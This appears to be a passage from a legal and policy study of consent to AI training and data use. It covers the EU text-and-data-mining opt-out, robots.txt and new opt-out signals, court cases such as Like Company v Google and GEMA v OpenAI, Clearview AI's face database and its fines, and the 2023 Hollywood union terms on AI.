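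The authors who sued over Books3 didn't yet know about the millions of files from LibGen and PiLiMi. Their lawyers found those files through *discovery*, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. The settlement covers only those two libraries, so the payment depends almost entirely on what the lawyers found.

An accurate training-data summary might not have revealed the two pirate libraries even if AB 2013 had been in force. The law covers data that developers use to build the systems they release, and Anthropic maintains that it never trained a released model on those libraries.

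## Opting out of AI training in the EU and on the web

In the United States, a judge decides whether a developer needed permission to train only after the copying has happened. The EU answered much of that question in advance with Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive, which lets anyone, including companies, copy works for *text and data mining* without paying the copyright owners. The directive defines this as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations.

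The exception applies only if whoever copies the work has lawful access to it and the owner has not reserved the right to mine it. The owner must make this reservation expressly and "in an appropriate manner", which for anything public online means in a machine-readable form. Gauci observes in *AI and the redefinition of law in code* that machines now interpret rules that lawmakers once wrote for human readers. Owners can't opt out of a separate exception, Article 3, which covers research organisations, libraries and museums.

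EU copyright is otherwise opt-in, because the owner has the exclusive right to authorise or prohibit copying. Article 4 instead allows copying for text and data mining unless the owner opts out, so a novelist who objects has to act before the developer does. She has to learn that the exception exists, choose a technical signal and publish it before a crawler copies her work.

The usual defence of this default is that bargaining over billions of pages would take too much time and money. A newspaper can easily opt out by adding a line to one file, but opting out is much harder for people who don't run the websites that carry their work.

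### How a website refuses

The usual signal is *robots.txt*, a plain text file that a website keeps in a fixed place. Crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically, should read it first. Martijn Koster, a Dutch engineer, proposed the convention in 1994, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published a formal version in 2022. A short file might look like this:

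```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The first line names the crawler that the next line applies to, here GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data. `Disallow: /` asks GPTBot to fetch nothing, because every address on the site starts with a slash. Google-Extended is a name that Google looks for rather than a crawler. Google uses it to decide whether it may train its Gemini models on the pages its crawlers collect and draw on those pages for Gemini's answers (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Google-Extended*). The asterisk stands for every crawler that the file doesn't name, and the last line asks those crawlers to stay out of one folder.

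The asterisk covers crawlers from companies the site's owner has never heard of, so they may take everything outside the drafts folder. The owner therefore has to keep adding names as new companies appear.

A robots.txt file does not block crawlers. The server sends the page to any program that requests it, and under the 2022 standard the file's rules are "not a form of access authorization". In December 2025, the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had bypassed a technical protection by ignoring robots.txt came before a federal judge in New York, who reasoned the same way and compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

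In the EU, a reservation has some legal force, because a developer that ignores a valid one can no longer rely on Article 4. The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations. The EU's voluntary code of practice for those models, which is separate from the code on labelling, commits signatories to following robots.txt. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused.

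### Which refusals count

Judges have found it harder to decide what else counts as machine-readable. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's website in 2021. LAION was assembling a free list of nearly six billion captioned images, which the makers of Stable Diffusion later used. The agency's terms of use forbade the use of automated programs.

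The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception, but remarked that a reservation in ordinary language might well be machine-readable, since AI can now interpret one. Hamburg's higher court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, but it judged the reservation by the technology of 2021, and Kneschke hadn't shown that crawlers could interpret such a sentence then.

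Under that approach, a sentence that was not a valid opt-out against a crawler in 2021 can be valid against one that visits today. It would be awkward for a company that sells chatbots to argue now that its software can't understand "no AI training". Running a language model over every site's terms takes some computing power, but a crawler would need to do it only occasionally for each site.

Even a robots.txt file can fail if it names too few crawlers. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against DPG Media and other publishers in a case over HowardsHome, a news-monitoring service. The publishers' files refused several AI crawlers by name, but not HowardsHome's.

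### Like Company v. Google

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has final authority to interpret the directive, now has its first case about generative AI. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, describes how it began. Like Company runs several Hungarian websites that are funded by advertising. In July 2023, one of them reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton.

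A user later asked Gemini to summarise the article. The chatbot described a special pool that measured 25 by 15 metres, with a depth of 5 metres and a volume of 1,000 cubic metres, and added that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. None of this was in the article. (A pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.)

Like Company is relying on the right, separate from copyright, that Article 15 of the same directive gives press publishers over the online use of their publications by internet services. The Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. Maciej Szpunar, one of the advocates general who advise the Court before it decides, delivered *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) on 3 November.

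He advised the Court not to answer the training questions. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he didn't regard training as an "online use" of a press publication. A publisher can't show that its work is in the training data if it can't see that data, and American authors face the same problem before discovery.

Szpunar gave his view of training anyway, but warned that some of his remarks on hypothetical matters were provisional. He concluded that Article 4 generally allows developers to train language models on protected works. He also applied the *three-step test*, under which every copyright exception must cover only special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. He found that the test didn't call for a narrower reading of Article 4.

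Copyright owners have their best argument at the second and third steps. They can argue that legislators in 2019 had data analysis in mind, and that a system that writes articles competes with the articles it learned from in a way that a statistical study doesn't. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study with funding from Google, argue instead that Article 4 covers training unless the owner has validly opted out. Szpunar's advice is much closer to their view.

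According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, Szpunar limits this freedom by barring developers from collecting from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, and from bypassing technical protections. Developers must also respect owners' reservations of rights. Szpunar accepts robots.txt and Google-Extended as valid reservations, and even terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand them. This is more generous to owners than the Hamburg appeal ruling, although that ruling concerned the crawlers of 2021.

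Szpunar points owners to the training-data summaries that the AI Act requires as a way to check whether a developer has respected a refusal. The summaries list only the largest sources by domain, so they would help a national newspaper more than a site about one lake.

### Answers built from retrieved articles

The questions about answers concern *retrieval-augmented generation*, which Google calls *grounding*. The chatbot looks up web pages after the user asks a question and writes its answer from them, so an article can be used in an answer even if no developer ever trained on it.

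Szpunar considers grounding an online use of the article, so the press publishers' right applies. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), its press release on the opinion, he sees two ways in which a chatbot can infringe the publisher's right to control copying:

- It reaches the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall.
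- Its answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

If an article's wording shows up systematically in answers on its subject, the chatbot also infringes the right to make the article available to the public. The provider is responsible if such use is part of its business model or if it hasn't taken credible and effective steps to prevent it.

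Anyone may still report the facts in an article, because the right protects the publisher's investment and doesn't grant a monopoly on the news. Szpunar thought that Like Company's one example probably didn't infringe. An answer full of invented details can contain little of the article's wording, though it may still harm a site the user named in the question. A correct summary in new words would also be lawful, and the site could still lose the visit and the advertising income from it.

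Szpunar rejected Google's argument that a publisher who puts articles online for free implicitly licenses chatbots to reuse them. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Third European court decision on the general purpose TDM exception is out* (2025) describes an earlier Hungarian case in which the defendant similarly argued that the publisher had consented by not excluding the defendant's bots in robots.txt. The defendant won on appeal, but on the basis of the mining exception and the exception for short extracts rather than consent.

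In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition law scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026) criticizes the opinion's economics. He counts 34 assumptions about markets, 18 of them without a source. The central one is that publishers can bargain with the companies that use their articles, and he writes that no competition authority has found this. If he is right, a legal power to refuse may be worth little to a publisher that can't afford to use it.

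The opinion doesn't bind the Court, though the judges often follow such advice. They have begun deliberating and hadn't ruled by early December 2026.

### Song lyrics inside a model

A German court has found a limit to Article 4 that applies whether or not rightsholders opt out. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". ChatGPT had reproduced all or most of the lyrics in reply to simple requests.

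The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA in November 2025. It reasoned that lyrics are too long and distinctive for such a match to be chance, so the model must have *memorised* them, meaning that training had fixed them in its weights. The court treated this as copying because software can turn the numbers in the weights back into words. Article 4 allows copying to extract information about works, but the court held that keeping the work itself in the model goes beyond this. It also held OpenAI, not the users who typed the requests, responsible for the lyrics in the answers. The ruling was open to appeal.

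A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled in Getty's case against Stability AI that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on, because its weights didn't store them. The two courts had different evidence, since GEMA could show, in its case, that the lyrics appeared in the model's output.

An owner who can do that has a claim even if she never opted out, and she doesn't need to see the training data to prove it. But models mostly memorise text that occurs many times in their data, so they are more likely to memorise a hit song's lyrics, which appear on hundreds of sites, than a little-known novel, most of which may not appear on any.

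### How many sites refuse, and how many crawlers comply

Longpre and colleagues documented the first wave of refusals in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). Within about a year, robots.txt rules had closed off 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection of web pages, and 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources.

Refusal has since become normal among news publishers but remained unusual elsewhere. Around the end of 2025, BuzzStream, a marketing software company, read the robots.txt files of about 100 leading British and American news sites and found that 79% refused at least one training crawler. In mid-2025, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, looked at the 10,000 most popular domains and found that about 14% of the robots.txt files there had any rule for AI crawlers. Under Article 4, the owners of the other 86% count as having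 given permission, whether or not they ever thought about it.

Compliance is harder to measure. *Scrapers Selectively Respect Robots.txt Directives* (Kim, Bock et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers changed the robots.txt rules on a university's websites and tracked how 130 self-identified bots reacted over 40 days. The bots obeyed strict rules less often than lenient ones, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the robots.txt file. One university's sites may not be typical, but because the researchers changed the rules themselves, they could see whether a bot's behaviour changed in response.

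TollBit, which charges AI companies for access to publishers' pages, compares its customers' traffic with their robots.txt files. It found that the share of AI bot requests for pages those files disallow rose from 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells a remedy for the problem. Some of the requests also come from chatbots fetching a page because a user asked for it, which AI companies tend to treat differently from collecting training data.

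The share of crawler requests that are for robots.txt is not evidence that AI companies ignore the file, or that they obey it. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to more than 50 publishers' sites in 30 days, and that only 0.15% of the requests were for robots.txt. But a crawler needs to read the file only now and then. If each of the four companies read it once a day on each of 50 sites, that would be 6,000 requests in a month, far fewer than the 1.5 million that make up 0.15% of a billion.

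Most of these counts also miss crawlers that hide who they are, so the published rates of non-compliance are probably too low. In August 2025 Cloudflare registered new websites that no search engine had listed, forbade all bots in robots.txt and then asked the AI search service Perplexity about them. Perplexity answered with details from the pages. Cloudflare concluded that Perplexity was using crawlers disguised as an ordinary web browser, which Perplexity disputed.

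### Blocking and charging

A site can also block crawlers at the network level. The server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, inspects each request and returns an error to blocked crawlers instead of the page. It recognises crawlers by their declared names, network addresses and behaviour, such as fetching thousands of pages in a few minutes. A disguised crawler can still get through, but this takes effort.

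Blocking may also strengthen the owner's legal position. Under Szpunar's reasoning, a chatbot that bypasses an effective barrier infringes the press publisher's right, regardless of how it words its answer.

In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. For those sites, a private company's settings reversed the EU legislature's default, so owners who do nothing are again treated as refusing.

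Cloudflare also began testing a way for sites to charge crawlers. Its network answers a crawler's request with a price and the web's standard code for "payment required", and the crawler can repeat the request with an agreement to pay. If a site with 2,000 pages charges one cent a page, a developer pays $20 to copy the whole site once and can then train several models on the copies unless the terms forbid it. Charging per crawl works better for grounding, where a chatbot may fetch the same page every time someone asks about the news.

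### One signal for several companies

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a proposal to the IETF for a single refusal that would cover all participating developers. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, reproduces its example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The more specific line prevails, so the site refuses training on everything except its press kit. The proposal puts the refusal where a crawler's name would normally go because Google's software discards any line in robots.txt that it doesn't recognise, and it would have discarded a new kind of instruction.

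OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* calls the effort voluntary and promises support "in the coming months". Microsoft plans to start on 1 February 2027 and Google in early 2027. Anthropic is already rolling out support, and Meta hasn't committed to it.

The signal has four large gaps:

- It has no effect on crawling. A developer that honours it may still fetch the page, and has agreed only not to train on it.
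- A site that doesn't add the new lines has stated no preference, even if its file already refuses every crawler with an asterisk. Alex Springer of SPUR, a publishers' coalition, objects that the draft treats training as permitted by default.
- The companies haven't promised to avoid text from third-party scrapers or from Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes free copies of billions of web pages. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents online publishers, calls the signal "window dressing" for this reason, though he sees some value in one more control.
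- It says nothing about grounding.

Google and Microsoft handle that last gap in opposite ways. Google will treat a site that uses the signal as if it had refused Google-Extended, unless the site sets Google-Extended separately. Since Google-Extended covers both training and grounding, a publisher that uses the signal only to keep its articles out of training also keeps Gemini from drawing on them for its answers. Microsoft offers a separate setting for grounding, which is allowed by default. Neither company's approach affects ordinary search listings.

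Google has a separate opt-out for the AI answers in its search results. When it arrived in June, publishers couldn't yet get the click data they needed to estimate what they would lose by opting out, according to *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026). This supports Schrepel's doubts about bargaining, because a publisher can't negotiate well without that estimate.

Refusals can also expire. Some sites have used two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, to keep pages out of Microsoft's AI products. Sasson reports that the tags will stop working for that purpose on 1 March 2027, and that Microsoft will ignore them across a whole site as soon as it finds one of the new preferences there. An owner who switches ten of 1,000 pages to the new preferences would remove the protection from the other 990.

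The IETF's own work is slower. Its AI Preferences group has been drafting a common vocabulary, and *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) had reached version eight by September. A companion draft, *AI Preference Attachment* (IETF, 2025), would let a server send the preference with each file, as a short line such as `Content-Usage: train-ai=n`. Neither draft is a standard yet.

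### A working photographer

Suppose the photographer who took the picture of the woman wants to keep her work out of AI training. She has 40 pictures on her own website and several hundred on the sites of newspapers, wedding venues, a stock agency and former clients. She adds every refusal described above to her own site, but this protects only the 40 pictures there.

An artist whose work appears on other people's websites depends on them to opt out, because robots.txt applies to a whole website and only whoever runs the site can change it. If a picture appears on three sites and each independently has an even chance of refusing crawlers, all three refuse only one time in eight, and a crawler needs only one copy. Liu and colleagues surveyed about 200 professional artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. The artists badly wanted tools like robots.txt, but many had never heard of it or had no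 control over the file on the sites that showed their work.

A photographer can record her refusal to allow AI training in the image file itself. The photo metadata standard used by news agencies has a field for reserving data mining rights, and this metadata travels with the file. But social media platforms often strip metadata, and screenshots don't include it. The IETF draft would let a server send a preference with each file, but whoever runs the website would set that preference.

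Her older pictures are less protected. LAION made its list in 2021, and developers trained on the listed images long before most of today's opt-out signals existed. Article 4 lets those who mine data keep their copies for as long as the mining requires, and the directive doesn't specify how a later refusal affects existing copies. Refusing now can keep future crawlers away, but it can't remove her pictures from the weights of a model already trained on them.

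Kneschke's case shows that she can't expect much from a court. He lost twice, even though he knew from LAION's public list which picture it had copied, and the agency's terms had forbidden bots before the copying. Most photographers would have less evidence, because commercial developers rarely publish lists of the images they copy.

The woman in the picture can't opt out under Article 4, because only a rightholder can make a reservation and she doesn't own the copyright in the photograph.

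## Clearview AI and consent to the use of faces

Privacy law, unlike copyright, gives photographed people rights over measurements of their faces. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before taking these measurements. In the EU, companies need a legal justification and must meet stricter conditions because the data are biometric. Clearview AI, a New York company that sells face searches to the police, collected billions of photos of faces without asking the people in them. In Illinois, lawsuits forced it to change its business and give up part of its value. European authorities have fined it almost €100 million and apparently collected nothing.

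### How the face search works

The UK Upper Tribunal's *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) reproduces an account of Clearview's system from an earlier hearing. Programs called scrapers copy pictures from public web pages, along with each page's address, any accompanying text and the name on a social media profile. Clearview discards pictures without a face. For every face, an algorithm calculates a *facial vector*, a long list of numbers that act like coordinates, with similar faces close together.

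A police officer uploads a picture of an unknown person. The system calculates the picture's vector and returns up to 120 stored pictures with similar vectors, each with a link to the page it came from. A green circle indicates a very close likeness, and an amber circle indicates a weaker one. The system gives no probability that two pictures show the same person, so the officer has to decide whether they do.

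Clearview had over 20 billion images in October 2022 and more than 60 billion by May 2025, according to Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech legal analysis. If the woman's photograph was on a public page, it could well be among them. Her photographer's robots.txt file would offer little protection. Clearview's own general crawlers skip sites whose files bar search engines, but its contractors' scrapers, which target particular sites, ignore the file. Neither the crawlers nor the scrapers collect images from password-protected pages.

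### What the two laws require

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers scans of face geometry but not ordinary photographs. A private company must tell a person in writing that it is collecting their scan, why, and for how long, and must get their written release. It may not sell the scan even if the person agrees, so that part of the law is a rule of inalienability.

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a person whose face is scanned without her consent can sue without waiting for a regulator. The Act sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that she doesn't need to show harm beyond the violation itself.

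The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's rights. Article 9 also forbids using biometric data to identify someone unless one of ten exceptions applies, including explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". As in Illinois, a photograph doesn't count as biometric data until software extracts a template from it.

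The exception for public data doesn't seem to protect Clearview, though it looks like the company's best defence because Clearview copies only public pictures. A woman who posts a holiday picture has published the picture but not a template of her face. Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* sets out the objections that the British charity and its partners made in their 2021 complaints, including that the exception doesn't apply. Vlačihová quotes the French regulator's related point that people who put pictures online don't reasonably expect a company to build a police search tool from them.

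### European fines and orders

Seven European authorities have ruled against Clearview:

| Country | Year | Fine | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (Hamburg) | 2021 | None | Delete one man's template |
| France | 2021–2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying | Stop processing and delete data within two months |
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Delete Italians' data |
| UK | 2022 | £7.55 million | Delete UK residents' data and stop processing it |
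| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Delete data on people in Greece and stop collecting it |
| Austria | 2023 | None | Erase one complainant's data and appoint an EU representative |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, plus up to €5.1 million for not complying | Four orders that effectively require it to stop operating in the EU |

Clearview's EU fines total €95.7 million, excluding the extra Dutch penalty. noyb, an Austrian privacy group, writes that Clearview ignored the EU decisions and never challenged them in court. Clearview didn't object to the Dutch fine, so it can no longer appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

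Clearview appears to have paid none of these fines. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reported in 2025 that the Italian fine was unpaid and that Italians' data were still on the company's servers. Werner (2024), in a later update to *Dutch DPA Fines Clearview AI €30.5 Million for Illegal Data Collection*, reports that the Dutch fine was unpaid in mid-2025. The French regulator imposed its second fine after Clearview sent no proof of compliance. Vlačihová reports that the Greek authority couldn't deliver its decision.

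There is no good evidence that Clearview has deleted Europeans' data as a group. Hoan Ton-That, then its chief executive, argued that this was impossible, saying in a statement quoted in *France fines Clearview AI maximum possible for GDPR breaches* that nobody can tell from a public photo whether a person is a French citizen. That is true, but the French order concerned people in France, whatever their citizenship. Clearview had also already filtered pictures by place, at least roughly, for Illinois.

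### The dispute over UK jurisdiction

Clearview appealed only in the UK, where the courts are still deciding whether the regulator had the power to act. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, and that law covers foreign companies whose use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK.

In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal found that Clearview's work related to monitoring, because its police clients were finding out where people were and what they were doing as well as identifying them. But the tribunal ruled for Clearview because the clients were foreign governments and it thought the law excluded work done for them.

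The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. It held that the exclusion covers activities that EU member states kept under their own control, not a private company's sale of services to a foreign police force. It also read "monitoring" broadly, to include automatically collecting and sorting people's data for possible later use, even if no human ever looks at the results.

Clearview got permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) summarises the arguments from a document that Privacy International filed against the company. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone or that its work relates to its clients' monitoring, and argues that its services to foreign states are outside the law in any case. Privacy International replies that a private company can't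 rely on a government's immunity. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that Clearview also told the court a deletion order could end its business.

The court had not announced a ruling by early December. If the regulator wins, the case goes back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has not yet decided whether the fine was justified, more than four years after the regulator imposed it. If the tribunal upholds the fine, the regulator will still have to collect the money from a company with no British office.

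### What the Illinois lawsuits achieved

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in Illinois state court in May 2020, and they settled in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its face database. It also bars the company from serving anyone in Illinois, including the police, for five years. Clearview had to offer Illinois residents a form for blocking their faces from search results and spend $50,000 advertising it. Residents must upload a photograph to use the form.

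The limit on private buyers matters because Clearview's customers had included private companies, among them Walmart and Bank of America, according to noyb. Clearview had already told a court in May 2020 that it was cancelling its private accounts, so the settlement mostly made a voluntary promise binding. The settlement did not restrict sales to police in other states or to federal agencies. The ban on serving Illinois expires in 2027.

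After the settlement, Clearview blocked pictures in its database that had location data from Illinois. It also stopped creating templates from pictures that had Illinois metadata, came from servers with Illinois addresses, or appeared on pages with words such as "Chicago" in the web address. This filter can miss many pictures, since Clearview estimated in January 2022 that only 2% of its images had location data. It would probably miss a picture of a Chicago woman that was posted on a friend's profile and hosted in California.

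Other people brought class actions, which a federal court in Illinois combined. A large award could have bankrupted Clearview. If a million Illinois residents had each won $1,000, it would have owed $1 billion, more than four times the parties' $225 million valuation of the company. So the settlement that a federal judge approved in March 2025 gave the class a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $52 million at that valuation. The class receives money if Clearview goes public, merges or is sold. Alternatively, the class's representative can ask by September 2027 for 17% of the company's revenue since the approval.

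If a million people filed claims and Clearview did well enough to pay, each would get about $52 before lawyers' fees. The settlement gives the victims a financial interest in the growth of a business that sells searches of their faces. More than 20 state attorneys general objected, partly because it didn't require Clearview to change what it does.

### Why the European fines had less effect

The GDPR is at least as strict as the Illinois law, and the European fines were larger than the class's stake. The outcomes differed because of who could bring a case and where the company keeps its assets.

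Clearview is a Delaware company with its head office in New York. An American court can order it to pay and seize its property if it refuses, so ignoring a lawsuit there would have been very risky. It has no office or known assets in Europe. Guido Scorza, a member of the Italian authority, complained that no international convention exists for enforcing such a fine. He was working with the US Federal Trade Commission just to notify Clearview officially of the decision, hoping that an American judge would then enforce it.

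Private lawsuits also mattered. In Illinois, lawyers could bring a case for a share of the award, and the fixed damages gave them reason to do so even though no single person had lost much money. Europeans can also sue under the GDPR, but it sets no minimum payment, and a European court's judgment would be just as hard to enforce against Clearview's assets. A company with an office in Paris would probably have had more to fear from the French authority than from a claimant seeking $1,000.

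European law did work against Clearview's customers. UK clients ran 721 trial searches between June 2019 and March 2020. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using the tool, and the Dutch regulator has warned that Dutch organisations can expect heavy fines if they use it. Regulators can enforce the law against these customers because their offices and budgets are within the regulators' jurisdiction. This protects the woman from a face search by her own police force, but not from one by police in Panama or Brazil, where Clearview had clients when the UK fined it.

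Some European regulators and campaigners are now trying to hold the company's managers personally responsible. The Dutch authority said it would look into fining the directors. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some breaches of data protection law are crimes. If prosecutors take up the case, executives could risk arrest when they travel to Europe. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that build face databases by untargeted scraping, a practice on the same list as nudification tools. Consent and legitimate interests are no defence under that ban, but a regulator would have the same trouble collecting a fine.

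### What transparency contributed

Few people knew about Clearview until *The New York Times* exposed it in January 2020. The first class action followed within days, the ACLU's case four months later and the European complaints in 2021. Without the newspaper's reporting, the Illinois law would have protected nobody from Clearview, because people can't sue over a face template they don't know about. Illinois and European law had both required Clearview to tell people what it was collecting, but it hadn't done so.

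The GDPR also gives people a *right of access*, which lets them ask a company what data it holds on them. Matthias Marx, a German, made such a request and learned that Clearview had his face, and his complaint led to the Hamburg order. Privacy International and its partners also based their complaints partly on access requests. People can learn much the same thing from these requests as they could from the membership access that Shen and colleagues wanted for training data. Clearview can answer them easily because its product is built to find a face among billions.

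But the right of access depends on the company's cooperation. The Dutch authority found that Clearview was not answering access requests, according to TechCentral.ie. A company willing to ignore a rule about permission can just as easily ignore one about disclosure.

Public records reveal some of Clearview's customers, though often late. Kimery (2026) found in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the US Bureau of Indian Affairs was using the tool months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person cases. Such records show that an agency runs searches, but the woman can't learn from them whether a search returned her face.

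### Solving crimes and free speech

Clearview's supporters point to the crimes it helps solve. Clearview AI's *Long Island Missing Child Rescue Operation Results in Successful Location* (2026) announced that an operation with the National Child Protection Task Force, a non-profit, had located 34 missing children and teenagers. This is the company's own account, and the total is weak evidence of how many of the children the police would have missed without face searches. Still, a tool that links an unknown face to a named profile plausibly finds some people who would not be found otherwise.

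Requiring consent also works poorly for policing. Suspects would not agree to a search, and a database of people who had consented would be of little use for finding them. This is a good reason for lawmakers to decide when the police may search faces, as they do for homes and phones, with a judge's approval for serious cases. It is a much weaker reason to let a private company decide whose faces to collect and which governments may search them.

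Searching a large database also produces false matches. Clearview scored above 99% in a US government accuracy test, but if the software wrongly matched one unrelated image in a billion, a search of 60 billion images would return about 60 pictures of strangers. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid for thefts in Louisiana after a mistaken face match, reportedly from Clearview, and he spent nearly a week in jail.

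In court, Clearview relied mainly on free speech. It argued that the pictures are public and that the First Amendment protects collecting and analysing public information, as a search engine does. It added that it couldn't get consent from billions of strangers, so the Illinois law amounted to a ban on its product. xAI makes a related argument against California's disclosure law, so American companies can attack both consent and disclosure rules on free-speech grounds.

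The comparison with a search engine is partly persuasive. The state could not forbid a detective to look through public photographs for a familiar face, and Clearview's software does the same thing faster. The ACLU replied that calculating a face template is conduct, like taking a fingerprint, which identifies a person for life, from a glass left in plain view.

The Illinois state judge let the ACLU's case proceed in August 2021. She applied intermediate scrutiny because creating templates mixes speech with conduct, and found that the law left Clearview free to collect public photographs and search them in other ways. She thought Clearview had caused its own difficulty in getting consent by creating billions of templates before considering whether the law allowed it. The federal judge in the class action also rejected Clearview's free-speech argument for dismissal. Both cases then settled,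 so no appeals court has ruled on the argument in either.

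## Disclosure and consent in Hollywood's writers' and actors' contracts

Hollywood's studios have to negotiate with writers and actors, whose unions are strong enough to stop production, whereas Clearview collected billions of faces without negotiating with the people they belonged to. Both unions went on strike in 2023, partly over AI, and won contract terms on it that year. The writers' terms rely mostly on disclosure and the actors' terms mostly on consent. The same employers accepted both, since the big studios and streaming services bargain jointly through the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP). Both unions renegotiated in 2026, and the new contracts last until 2030.

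### A writer with an AI draft

Suppose a studio has a chatbot produce a screenplay and hires a writer to fix it. Without special rules, the studio could call the job a rewrite, which has a lower minimum fee than a new screenplay. It could also treat the chatbot's draft as the original work, which would weaken the writer's claim to credit.

The Writers Guild of America (2023) agreed to terms that remove both advantages. An AI program is not a writer under the contract, and its text is not literary material. If a company gives a writer unpublished AI-written material and tells her to base her work on it, the company must tell her that AI produced it and pay her at least the full minimum for a screenplay, plus an additional sum that applies when a writer has no assigned material to start from. The AI draft can't count as source material for the credits or disqualify her from the *separated rights*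 that a writer can keep in an original story, such as payments for sequels. If the company later hires a second writer to revise her script, he gets only the rewrite fee.

A company also may not require a writer to use a program that generates text, though it may require her to use one that checks for plagiarism. She needs the company's consent to use a chatbot herself. But she has no separate right to refuse to work from an AI draft, so if she objects to doing so, she has to turn down the job.

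This disclosure is more useful than a label on a picture because it goes to one person before she does the work and lets her know what she can charge. But it depends on the company telling the truth. An AI draft can look like any other script, and a studio that hid its origin would save the difference between the two fees.

If an earlier writer used AI with the company's consent, the contract treats the result as that writer's own literary material, not as something AI produced, so the company doesn't seem to have to tell the next writer that AI was used. But Writers Guild of America West's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page of advice for members, states that companies must also disclose material that incorporates AI-generated text. The AI terms don't require anyone to tell the audience.

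### A background actor and a scan

Background actors fill out a scene, usually without speaking. According to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*, the studios had wanted to scan them, pay them for half a day and then use the scans for any purpose, including AI training. The studios denied this during the strike and said their proposal covered only the film the actor was hired for.

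SAG-AFTRA (2023), the actors' union, agreed terms for *digital replicas*, which are computer-made copies of a performer's voice or likeness that appear in scenes the performer never acted in. Suppose a producer hires a woman for one day as a passenger in a railway station and wants to scan her. The producer must tell her at least 48 hours in advance, or when booking her if that is later. She must sign or initial her consent separately from the rest of her paperwork. Before using the replica in new footage, the producer must also give her a "reasonably specific description" of what it will do and get her consent to that. What she can charge depends on the use:

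| What the producer wants to do | Minimum payment |
|---|---|
| Scan her on a day when she is already working | Her normal pay, with the scan counted as working time |
| Scan her on a day when she isn't working | One day's pay |
| Put her replica in another crowd scene in the same film | None |
| Give her replica a principal role in the same film | A principal performer's minimum for each day the role would have taken, plus any *residuals* (payments for later showings) |
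| Put her replica in the background of a different film | A background actor's daily minimum, as the floor for bargaining |

The producer can get her consent to the first four uses in her hiring paperwork, but it may not ask for her consent to the last until after it has hired her. This protects her when she has the least bargaining power, since a person who needs the day's work may agree to terms she would otherwise refuse.

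The apparent loophole in the third row is limited because the producer may not use her replica to avoid hiring her, or use replicas in place of the background actors it must hire on union terms. That requirement covers only a limited number of background actors per scene, and beyond that number a digital crowd can replace people. The rules also don't cover "tiling", copying footage of a crowd to make it look bigger.

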